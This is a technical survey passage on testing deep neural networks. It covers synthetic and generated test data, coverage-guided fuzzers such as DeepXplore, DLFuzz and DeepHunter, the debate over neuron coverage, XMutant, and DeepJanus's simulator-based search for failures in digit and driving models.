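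LANCE, a tool by Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), turns a real photograph into a counterfactual, a picture of the same scene with one thing changed. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. A text filter discards edits too close in meaning to the label. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption, changing as little else as possible. In one example, changing the huskies in front of a dog sled to schnauzers stopped ResNet-50 from recognising the sled.

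Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that a diffusion process had redrawn using changed captions. Accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. As a control, they redrew the photographs without changing the captions. This changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the falls.

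### When the picture doesn't match its label

A generative model can produce an image of a ladle when the tester asked for a spatula, so the image gets the wrong label. Even a small rate of such errors matters when the model under test is accurate, because it makes few real mistakes and the mislabelled images can make up a large share of its apparent failures.

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on a ten-class task, and the generator draws the wrong class 5% of the time. Suppose also that the two make mistakes independently and choose among the nine wrong classes at random. Out of 10,000 pictures, the tester can expect roughly the following:

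| Picture matches its label? | Model recognises the picture? | Pictures | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9,025 | Pass |
| Yes | No | 475 | Failure |
| No | Yes | 475 | Failure |
| No | No, and its answer differs from the label | 22 | Failure |
| No | No, but its answer happens to equal the label | 3 | Pass |

The test reports 972 failures, or 9.7% of the pictures, so the model's accuracy appears to be 90.3%. In about half of the reported failures, the model's prediction is correct and the mismatch comes from a wrong label supplied by the generator.

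The share of reported failures in which the model is right grows as models improve. With the same generator and a model that is 99% accurate, the test reports about 594 failures, and the model is right in 495 of them. These counts hold only if the generator and the model make errors independently. If both confuse the same two classes, the generator may draw the wrong class and the model may mistake it for the intended one, so the test will pass.

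The same arithmetic casts doubt on LANCE's results. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the label was wrong for the other 5%, label errors alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by around 4 points, from about 80% on the original pictures. That would account for most of its 5.8-point fall, and a similar calculation would account for all of ConvNeXt's. The sample is too small to establish how much of either fall is real.

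### Tests from written requirements

Engineers of aircraft and medical devices have to trace each test to a written requirement. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, using requirements that each pair a condition with a permitted response. One requirement, based on Virginia's driving code, is that the network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The condition determines which pictures to generate, and the response serves as the oracle. Any output that doesn't accelerate passes, so the tester doesn't need an exact correct output for each picture.

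The method automatically labels the training images with terms such as "within 10 metres". It selects the images that meet a requirement's condition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, here by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The tester then generates new pictures, runs the network on them and checks its output against the response the requirement permits. Each requirement has its own fine-tuned generator, which took about 50 to 80 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Without fine-tuning, Flux produced less suitable driving pictures, in which the camera angle shifted and cars drove the wrong way.

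Mozumder and colleagues tried 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving scenes. About 92% of the generated pictures met their condition, according to separate classifiers trained to recognise the terms. The average for driving scenes was 82%. The classifiers also make mistakes, and some of the labels used to train them were wrong. For example, the dataset listed some faces as having wavy hair when they did not.

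The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, with a reported false-positive rate below 11.5%. That rate is a share of all tests, but a developer investigating failures needs to know what share of the failures is false. The two rates differ most for the requirement that the car accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of the tests for this requirement failed, and the reported false-positive rate was 11.3%. But all 30 failures that the researchers inspected were false, because each picture showed a vehicle within 10 metres and the requirement didn't apply.

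They suspected that the generator had not learned distances precisely. After they removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image didn't meet the condition either.

The requirement to slow down when a red or yellow light controls the car's lane led to a different problem. The network often failed to slow down, but although the pictures did show a red light, it was far down the road. The researchers suggest that a developer might add a distance limit to the requirement. A reported failure can therefore come from the wording of the requirement as well as from the generator or the network.

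### Filtering with a similar model

Testers often use another model to filter generated pictures. If that model tends to make the same mistakes as the model under test, the filter changes the failure rate the test is supposed to measure.

Suppose the model under test fails on 1,000 of 10,000 correctly labelled pictures, and the tester discards the 1,000 pictures that a second model misclassifies. If the two models make mistakes independently, the filter removes about 100 of the failures and leaves 900 among 9,000 pictures, so the failure rate is still 10%. If the models share 600 failures because those pictures are difficult, the filter removes 600 valid tests and leaves only 400 failures, so the failure rate appears to be 4.4%.

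For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction, keeping only pictures that four models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) all misclassified. This filter also collects mislabelled pictures, because a wrong label makes accurate models appear to fail together. In the ten-class example above, keeping only the pictures on which a single model disagrees with the label raises the mislabelled share from 5% to 51%. A human check was therefore essential, and Zhang and colleagues used student annotators, then paid workers. The final set has 4,835 pictures.

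Accuracy is much lower on it than on ImageNet. ResNet-101 falls from 68% to 13%, another version of CLIP from 68% to 22%, and the vision-language model LLaVA from 79% to 50%. LLaVA only had to choose between the correct class and one wrong class, so guessing would give 50%.

The four-model filter alone can produce scores this low, so the drops don't show how much unusual backgrounds and materials confuse the models. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP scored 11% and LLaVA 41%, both lower than on ImageNet-D. They take this as evidence that synthetic pictures can reveal failures shared by many models about as well as photographs can.

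Zhang and colleagues also compared four training methods that make ResNet-50 more robust to the blur and noise of ImageNet-C. None improved its accuracy on ImageNet-D, which stayed between 9% and 10%, and the researchers concluded that ImageNet-C doesn't accurately represent robustness. However, a ResNet-50 had helped choose the ImageNet-D pictures, so the test was especially hard for other versions of the same network.

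A filter's effect can be hard to predict. LANCE uses CLIP to check that the change in a picture matches the change in its caption, and CLIP is also one of the models it tests. The filter may remove pictures that CLIP misreads, or it may favour pictures whose new background is especially prominent to CLIP. CLIP's performance fell the most of the four models, but that doesn't show which effect was stronger.

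A similar bias arises when the training and test data come from the same generator. If the generator draws every ambulance with a red stripe, a model can learn to look for the stripe and then do well on the test. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) recommends testing on data from separately trained generators when no real data are available, which reduces the bias.

### Estimating accuracy for small groups

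Many medical and financial models work with tables of records, and an ordinary test set may contain only a few people from a minority group. If a model is 80% accurate for a group and the test set has 20 of its members, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

The measured figure could easily be 9 points too high or too low.

To reduce this error, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues trained a GAN for tabular data on the whole real test set, generated many synthetic records for the small group, and measured the model's accuracy on those (*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, 2023). They checked the estimates against large held-back sets of real records. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 with synthetic records and 20.3 with only the group's real test records. The synthetic estimates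 were much better, but still rough if these figures are percentage points, as they appear to be.

The generator is trained on the same test set, so it adds no new information about the small group. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the generator learning patterns from everyone's records and applying them to the small group. This works well if, say, age and blood pressure predict survival in similar ways for all patients. If they predict it differently in the small group, the generator may hide the difference the tester wanted to find.

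Several generators can be trained to show how uncertain an estimate is, based on how much their results vary. With five or ten generators, the intervals contained the true accuracy more often than intervals from resampling the real test set. But if all the generators make the same mistake, their agreement will be misleading. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when only a handful of real records exist.

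The same approach can estimate how a model will do on a different population. One experiment used cancer records from the United States to predict accuracy on British patients, assuming that only the distribution of some British features was known. Those features were drawn from the British distribution and the rest were generated. The estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted American test set. The method assumes that the remaining features depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries.

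### How far synthetic accuracy can be from real accuracy

Let $P$ be the distribution of real labelled examples in some condition and $Q$ the distribution of the synthetic ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set $A$ of labelled examples:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The examples that a model $f$ classifies correctly form one such set, and its probability is the model's accuracy. It follows that

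$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.08 and the model is 90% accurate on synthetic data, its accuracy on real data lies between 82% and 98%. Generating more synthetic data doesn't narrow this range. Going from 1,000 pictures to 100,000 cuts the standard error of the synthetic accuracy from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.1, but it doesn't bring the synthetic distribution closer to the real one.

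Testers rarely know this distance, and for images they have no practical way to measure it. The bound can also be too pessimistic. If a generator leaves a faint pattern in every picture and real photographs never contain it, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy on real photographs, even if the pattern has no effect on the model's predictions.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, avoid this problem by counting only differences that affect the model's loss, a number that measures how bad its answer is. They divide the possible examples into regions and compare the losses on real and synthetic examples within each one. With unlimited data, their lower bound on the real average loss $L_P$ is

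$$L_P(f) \ge L_Q(f) - \sum_i p_i d_i$$

where $L_Q$ is the average loss on synthetic data, $p_i$ is the probability that a real example falls in region $i$, and $d_i$ is the average difference in loss between a real and a synthetic example there. A pattern that the model ignores adds nothing to $d_i$.

Hoang Thanh and colleagues also give a version for testers with only a few real labelled examples. It builds one region around each real example, generates many synthetic examples, and keeps those that maximise the lower bound. They report better estimates than earlier methods on simulated and tabular data.

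The real examples still limit what this version can find. When a synthetic example and a real example share a region, the synthetic example's loss minus the absolute difference between their losses can't exceed the real example's loss. The lower bound therefore can't exceed a weighted average of the losses on the real examples. The synthetic data determine only the weights and how close the bound comes to that average. If the few real examples all happen to be easy, the bound will be low however many synthetic examples the tester generates.

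## Search guided by neuron coverage

The first guided-search tools for neural networks borrowed their method from ordinary software testing. Programmers often use fuzzing, which runs a program on many randomly altered inputs to look for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular number. Random inputs will almost never equal that number, but a coverage report at least shows that the faulty line has never run.

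Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because every image passes through the same lines of arithmetic. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for each of the 15 networks they examined, so they counted neurons instead of lines. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers that build on this idea. They write that it assumes tests which exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors.

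### Coverage criteria

For each input, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if at least one test raises its activation above a threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Take a network whose pictures have only two pixels, a left one $l$ and a right one $r$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It has three neurons:

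$$h_1 = \max(0,\, l - r), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, r - l), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, l + r - 1.5)$$

The first responds when the left pixel is brighter, the second when the right one is, and the third when both are bright. With a threshold of 0, four tests give these results:

| Test | $l$ | $r$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
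| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 3/3 |

A coverage-guided search would discard B, which activates no new neurons, and keep the other three. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If it were 0.3, D would activate no new neurons either, and coverage would stay at 2/3.

Three images are enough for full coverage here, and larger networks can also reach it quickly. DeepXplore needed about seven seconds and nine seed images to reach 100% coverage on each of three digit classifiers, although this excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Once every neuron is covered, the criterion can't guide the search any further.

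Later criteria set more targets per neuron. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe the main ones. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's normal range, taken from the training data, into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{sections of } n \text{ reached by } T)}{k\,|N|}$$

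Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ ranged from 0 to 1 in training, $h_3$ ranged from 0 to 0.5, and $k$ is 5. The four tests reach two sections of each neuron, or 6 of the 15 in total, so coverage is only 40%.

Boundary coverage measures whether tests push neurons outside their training ranges. Each neuron has one region above its highest training value and one below its lowest, and the score is the share of these $2|N|$ regions that the tests reach. If no training picture had raised $h_3$ above 0.2, test D would cover one of the six regions. Some regions may be impossible to reach. For example, none of the three neurons can output less than 0, so if each one's training minimum is 0, no test can cover the lower regions. Strong neuron activation coverage is a variant that counts only the upper regions.

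Surprise adequacy considers many neurons together and measures how unusual their activations are compared with those on the training data. One version collects the activations of a layer into a vector $a(x)$ and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the training data,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(a(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a(x)-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. For a single neuron, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.1, an activation of 0.7 has a surprise of 3.

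The score has no upper limit, so the tester turns it into a coverage measure by setting a range and dividing it into buckets. With ten buckets between 0 and 10, three tests with surprises of 3.2, 3.8 and 7.1 fill two buckets, for a surprise coverage of 20%. Coverage is high when the test inputs have many different degrees of surprise.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore looks for images on which several networks disagree and, at the same time, for images that activate unused neurons. It starts with an image that all the networks put in the same class $c$ and randomly selects one network, $F_j$, to push towards a different answer. At each step it also selects a neuron $n$ that no test has activated. It then changes the image to increase

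$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in class $c$ and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between keeping the other networks' answers, changing that of $F_j$ and activating the neuron.

Suppose three digit classifiers assign confidences of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 to the label "9", the third is $F_j$, and $\lambda_1$ is 1. The first two terms give 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.98. If a change to the image lowers the confidences to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, the value rises to 1.35, because the third classifier's confidence fell much more than the other two.

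To find such changes, DeepXplore computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels, adjusts it so that the image changes only in a permitted way, and takes a step in the adjusted direction. One rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. Another confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and a third adds tiny dark patches that resemble dirt. DeepXplore repeats these steps until $F_j$'s prediction differs from that of the other networks. It then saves the image, marks the neurons that the image activated as covered, and moves on to another seed.

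From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. The count depends heavily on which changes to the input are permitted. With only lighting changes allowed, the three networks that classify digits produced 827 to 1,968 disagreements. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, ran DeepXplore on digits with only noise in the upper-left corner allowed, and got 44 failures from 2,000 seeds.

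### DLFuzz

DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same job. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed this requirement by comparing one network's answer on the altered image with its own answer on the seed. DLFuzz changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \;-\; c \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j$$

where $c$ is the confidence in the original class, the $c_i$ are the confidences in the $k$ next most likely classes, and the $n_j$ are the activations of $m$ neurons that the tool is trying to activate. The default settings use four rival classes and ten neurons.

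DLFuzz keeps a list of images for each seed. It takes an image from the list, computes the gradient and makes a few small changes. If a changed image raises neuron coverage enough and stays very close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to the list as a new starting point. The required gain in coverage shrinks over time because new neurons become harder to activate. If the predicted class changes, DLFuzz records a failure and moves to the next image. Because of the strict limit on distance, DLFuzz tests only robustness to nearly invisible changes.

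Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on six image classifiers, with 20 seeds for each. On average, it produced over four times as many failing inputs as DeepXplore and covered 1.10% to 5.59% more neurons, depending on the classifier. But DeepXplore moves on after one failure per seed, while DLFuzz can save several, so the larger count doesn't mean that DLFuzz succeeded on more seeds. On one digit classifier, DeepXplore produced 20 failing inputs, one per seed, and DLFuzz produced 47.

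They also tried four ways of choosing which neurons to activate: those that past tests had covered often, those covered rarely, those with large weights, and those near the threshold. All four raised coverage by similar amounts. Since often-covered and rarely covered neurons are opposite choices, the selection rule probably matters little.

### DeepHunter

DeepHunter, by Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), is closer to an ordinary fuzzer. It doesn't use gradients and instead alters images at random, using coverage to decide which ones to build on. The loop works as follows:

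1. DeepHunter groups the seed images into batches, because a network can process many images at once, and puts the batches in a pool.
2. It picks a batch, giving priority to those it has seldom used, samples some images from it, and decides how many times to alter each one.
3. It applies a random transformation to an image and rejects the result if it breaks the limits on pixel change.
4. If the new image makes the network fail, DeepHunter saves it as a failure. Altered images that pass go into a new batch.
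5. It runs the network on the new batch and measures coverage. If the batch has covered anything new, it joins the pool and can supply images for further changes.

Failing images don't return to the pool. Coverage only decides which passing images are worth altering again.

The transformations are the familiar ones: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, slanting and rotation. Small changes can add up over many rounds until the image is unrecognisable, so DeepHunter allows only one of the last four, which move pixels, in an image's whole history. It can apply the others repeatedly within a limit. Let $L_0$ be the number of pixels that have changed and $L_\infty$ the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. An altered image is acceptable if

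$$L_\infty \le 255 \;\text{ when } L_0 < \alpha \times \text{size}, \qquad L_\infty < \beta \times 255 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, up to 15 of a digit's 784 pixels may change by any amount. If more pixels change, each must change by less than 51.

A rotated image differs from its seed at almost every pixel, even when the two look similar. DeepHunter therefore applies the same rotation to the original seed and measures later changes against that rotated copy. These bounds limit how far pixels change, but they don't test whether a person can still read the digit.

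The loop can use different coverage criteria, and Xie and colleagues ran it with six. TensorFuzz, another early fuzzer, works similarly but adds random noise to its inputs. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) note that TensorFuzz assesses coverage with an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which compares an input's activations with those already seen instead of counting individual neurons.

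### Does higher coverage produce better tests?

These tools raise coverage. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of ordinary test inputs. It is much less clear whether the extra coverage makes the tests better.

Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage is a useful measure of how thoroughly a test set exercises a network, partly because neurons respond to different features. In one digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and shared 74 of them, while images of different digits shared only 46. Coverage therefore reflects some differences between inputs. But a test set can include every digit, and so activate many neurons, without including an unusual 9 that the network misclassifies.

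The DeepXplore paper also reports runs on digits with and without the coverage term, using 2,000 seeds each time. In the runs with coverage, the term's weight, $\lambda_2$, was 1, ten times its value in the paper's main digit experiments.

| Run | Coverage term | Neuron coverage | Average distance from seed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 69.4% | 237.9 | 871 |
| 1 | Yes | 70.6% | 283.3 | 776 |
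| 2 | No | 66.7% | 194.6 | 789 |
| 2 | Yes | 67.8% | 253.2 | 680 |
| 3 | No | 68.9% | 170.8 | 734 |
| 3 | Yes | 70.2% | 182.7 | 658 |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 12% overall. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the average distance from the seed, their measure of diversity, increased. They were less concerned about the number of disagreements, since many failures can have the same cause.

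But distance from the seed is a weak measure of diversity. This experiment allowed only lighting changes, so a greater distance meant a brighter or darker picture and didn't show that the disagreements had more varied causes.

Kim and colleagues summarise more negative findings by other researchers. A 2019 study by Zenan Li and others found coverage criteria often less effective than adversarial methods. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage could make the generated inputs less natural, and that coverage could correlate negatively with fault detection. The coverage formula does not take into account whether an input is natural, so a picture of static that activates an unused neuron raises coverage just as a new style of handwriting does.

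*Graph-Based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engine* (2020) relates the limits of neuron coverage criteria to a basic difference between networks and hand-written programs. A programmer writes a branch to handle a particular case, so if the branch never runs, that case is untested. A neuron usually has no such specific role and may be active for thousands of unrelated images, so activating it once is little evidence that the network handles all of them correctly.

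The doubts extend beyond image classifiers. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an experiment with two networks that had learned to play Mountain Car, a simple control game, in which high neuron coverage was not related to high rewards. Rewards measure how well a network plays, so this is only indirect evidence about how well coverage finds faults.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between how many faults a test set reveals and how much of the network's behaviour it covers, two questions that this debate often mixes. A set of only edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the network's ordinary behaviour, and a broad set of easy inputs may do the opposite. They conclude that a good test set needs both kinds of input. On this view, a weak link between coverage and failures undermines the use of coverage as a guide to where failures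 are, though coverage can still be useful as a measure of breadth.

### Newer criteria

Yuan and colleagues responded to the early criticism in 2023 with NLC, short for Neural Coverage, which measures how activations vary together across a whole layer. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons, it averages the absolute values in the covariance matrix,

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

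and adds the results for all layers. It needs no threshold or number of sections, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments it outperformed the older criteria.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but this makes the final score depend on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first, because all four tests count, but 100 if they come last, because they are ignored.

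The effect also appears on real images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so NLC mostly measured that layer, although it is meant to reflect all of them. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it can still be useful for guiding a generator.

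They also dispute some of the evidence for it. Yuan and colleagues expected a good criterion to score 10,000 ordinary test images higher than 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Only NLC ranked the sets this way. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the perturbations, not to the tests' ability to reveal faults.

Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images lie closer to the network's decision boundaries, so they may be good tests. When they tested 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network, the ordinary images detected 44 and the altered images detected 46. This small difference shows that the ordinary set does not always detect more faulty versions.

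Input distribution coverage measures how well tests cover the space of inputs instead of neurons. It uses a variational autoencoder to describe images by a few latent features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It doesn't require access to the network's activations.

Li, Wong and colleagues kept the neuron criteria but tried to satisfy several at once. K-multisection coverage measures activations inside the normal range and boundary coverage measures those outside it, so searching for one can limit the other. Their program encodes a set of changes to an image as a list of numbers. In the code (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4) for an image with three regions, the first three numbers select the first and third regions to change, the next three give the type of change for each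 region, and the last three set its strength. The first region gets a level-2 brightness change and the third a level-4 contrast change.

An evolutionary algorithm combines and alters these codes, keeping a varied set of good compromises between the criteria. Li and colleagues report that their improvements raised coverage by about 12% on VGG16, a large image classifier, and about 40% on small digit classifiers. The new inputs also exposed errors. But higher coverage is only a benefit if coverage is a good guide, which is disputed.

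A fair test of coverage would run two searches with the same seeds, alterations and number of network runs. One would keep images that raise coverage, and the other would keep the same number of images at random. The number of tests must be equal because larger test sets tend to have more coverage and more failures, even if neither causes the other. The gains reported for NLC and for many-objective search don't settle this question, so it remains unproven that the newer criteria predict failures better than random selection does. Guo, Tao and colleagues still list the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

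Researchers still report neuron coverage, but often alongside more direct measures. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) reports three forms of neuron coverage, along with the share of seeds that led to a failure, the time per failure and the number of different wrong classes.

### Guidance from explanations

XMutant, Chen and colleagues' tool, uses the network's internals to find the parts of an input that most affect the current prediction, then changes those parts. It does not look for unused neurons.

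XMutant represents a handwritten digit as DeepJanus does, by curves with control points. It then computes a heat map $H$ that shows how strongly each pixel influences the prediction. One method, SmoothGrad, obtains this map by averaging gradients over several noisy copies of the image. XMutant assigns each pixel to a nearby control point and gives control point $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \sum_i \frac{H(p_i)}{\max(1, d_i)}$$

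where the $p_i$ are its pixels and $d_i$ is the distance from each pixel to the control point. Points near influential pixels get higher weights and are more likely to move. XMutant picks one at random according to these weights, moves it towards the centre of the influential area, redraws the digit and runs the classifier. If the answer is still correct, it computes a new heat map and repeats the process.

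Chen and colleagues compared this with DeepJanus's random changes, using the same sizes of movement and starting from almost 2,000 correctly classified digits. The table shows the percentage of digits that had led to a failure after a given number of changes, using SmoothGrad.

| Changes | Guided point and direction | Guided point, random direction | Random point and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
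| 100 | 44 | 11 | 6 |
| 200 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 500 | 96 | 55 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 78 | 70 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the direction. Choosing only the point adds five percentage points after 100 changes, and choosing the direction as well adds another 33. The advantage over random changes shrinks as the number of changes grows, so guidance mainly saves time when the tester can do many runs.

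XMutant also works on text. In film reviews, it finds influential words and either replaces them with synonyms or adds a synonym, such as changing "promptly" to "promptly and quickly". After 100 changes, the best versions of XMutant had made a sentiment classifier fail on 76% of the reviews, compared with 32% for random changes.

Ten people looked at misclassified digits from XMutant and the random method. They recognised about 90% of XMutant's images as digits, but only about 70% as the original digit, so roughly three in ten of its reported failures were not true misclassifications. The random method did worse on both measures.

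Chen and colleagues also compared XMutant with tools that edit pixels. XMutant made the classifier fail on 74% of the seeds and DLFuzz on 60%. FGSM, a simple adversarial attack that uses the gradient but not coverage, succeeded on 44%. DLFuzz's higher success rate than FGSM can't be attributed to neuron coverage, because the two also differ in how they calculate and limit their changes.

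## Search over explicit input models and simulators

XMutant draws its digits the same way as DeepJanus, which searches over an explicit model of the input instead of pixels. A driving test can also have such a model, with settings such as the bends of a road, the density of the fog and the moment a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A simulator turns these settings into pictures.

A failure found this way comes with a description, such as a road with a 12-metre bend, which is easier to act on than a grid of pixels. A simulator also records where the lane and the other cars are, so it can often supply an oracle without a human label. But the search can reach only what the settings describe, so it will never test a junction if the road model has none.

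### Drawing digits and roads

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, applied DeepJanus to handwritten digits and simulated roads. For a digit, a tracing program first turns the picture into Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve starts at $P_0$, ends at $P_3$ and bends towards two control points, $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^3 P_0 + 3(1-t)^2 t\, C_1 + 3(1-t)t^2\, C_2 + t^3 P_3, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

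Halfway along the curve, where $t = 0.5$, $C_1$ has a weight of 3/8. Moving it by 4 pixels therefore moves the middle of the curve by 1.5 pixels, while the ends stay fixed. DeepJanus moves one point at a time. The strokes stay smooth, but enough small moves can turn a 5 into a 6 or a scribble.

DeepJanus represents a road as a smooth curve through a series of points along its centre line. Each starting road has ten points, spaced 25 metres apart, and moving one of them changes the nearby bends. DeepJanus redoes the change if the altered road crosses itself, leaves a fixed square or ends where it began. BeamNG, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics, then builds the result as a two-lane road through green grass on a clear day.

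### Driving in a loop

A digit classifier runs once per test. A driving network runs many times, because each answer affects the next picture it receives:

1. The search proposes a road, and the simulator builds it.
2. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera.
3. The network returns a steering angle.
4. The simulator moves the car a short distance and renders the new view, and the network steers again.
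5. When the drive ends, the search scores it and proposes another road.

DeepJanus scores a drive by how close the car came to leaving its lane. If the lane has width $w$ and the car's centre is $d_t$ from the middle of the lane at time $t$, the score is

$$m = \min_t \left(\frac{w}{2} - d_t\right)$$

In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 metres from the middle scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.2 metres scores −0.2, which is a failure. A search for collisions can similarly use the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. Both scores help the search before any failure occurs, because a near miss is a better starting point for further changes than a safe drive.

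An error on a single frame is different from a failure of the whole system. Suppose a car travels at 15 miles per hour, the speed in these tests. If it points 10 degrees off course for one frame lasting a twentieth of a second, it drifts about 6 centimetres and can easily recover. If it stays 2 degrees off course, it drifts 23 centimetres a second and leaves a 4-metre lane in under nine seconds. A single-frame test that allows errors of 5 degrees would report the harmless error and miss the dangerous one. Small errors can also carry the car to positions that were rare in the training data, where the network may steer even worse.

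For this reason, the thousands of wrong steering angles that DeepTest reported can't be read as a count of cars leaving the road. Riccio and Tonella raise this objection against tools that alter single camera images. They couldn't run DLFuzz on the driving task because it would have had to alter a whole sequence of images while the car was moving. But their objection is based on how driving works, and they did not measure how often the two kinds of test give different results.

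### Where failures begin

Many search tools return only inputs on which the model fails. DeepJanus returns pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. The pairs trace the boundary at which the model starts to fail, which Riccio and Tonella call the frontier of behaviours.

The program begins with two copies of a seed and alters one of them. It then improves the pair $(a, b)$ on two scores. The first, which should be low, brings the pair to the boundary:

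$$f_{\text{boundary}} = \begin{cases} m(a)\,m(b) & \text{if the product is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For roads, $m$ is the distance score above. For digits, it is the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class. A pair with margins of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.18, and a pair with 0.6 and 0.05 scores 0.03. When one margin becomes negative, the score drops to −1. If both become negative, the product is positive again, so pushing both inputs deep into failure does not improve the score.

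The second score, which should be high, rewards variety:

$$f_{\text{quality}} = \text{distance to the nearest saved pair} \;-\; k \times \text{distance between } a \text{ and } b$$

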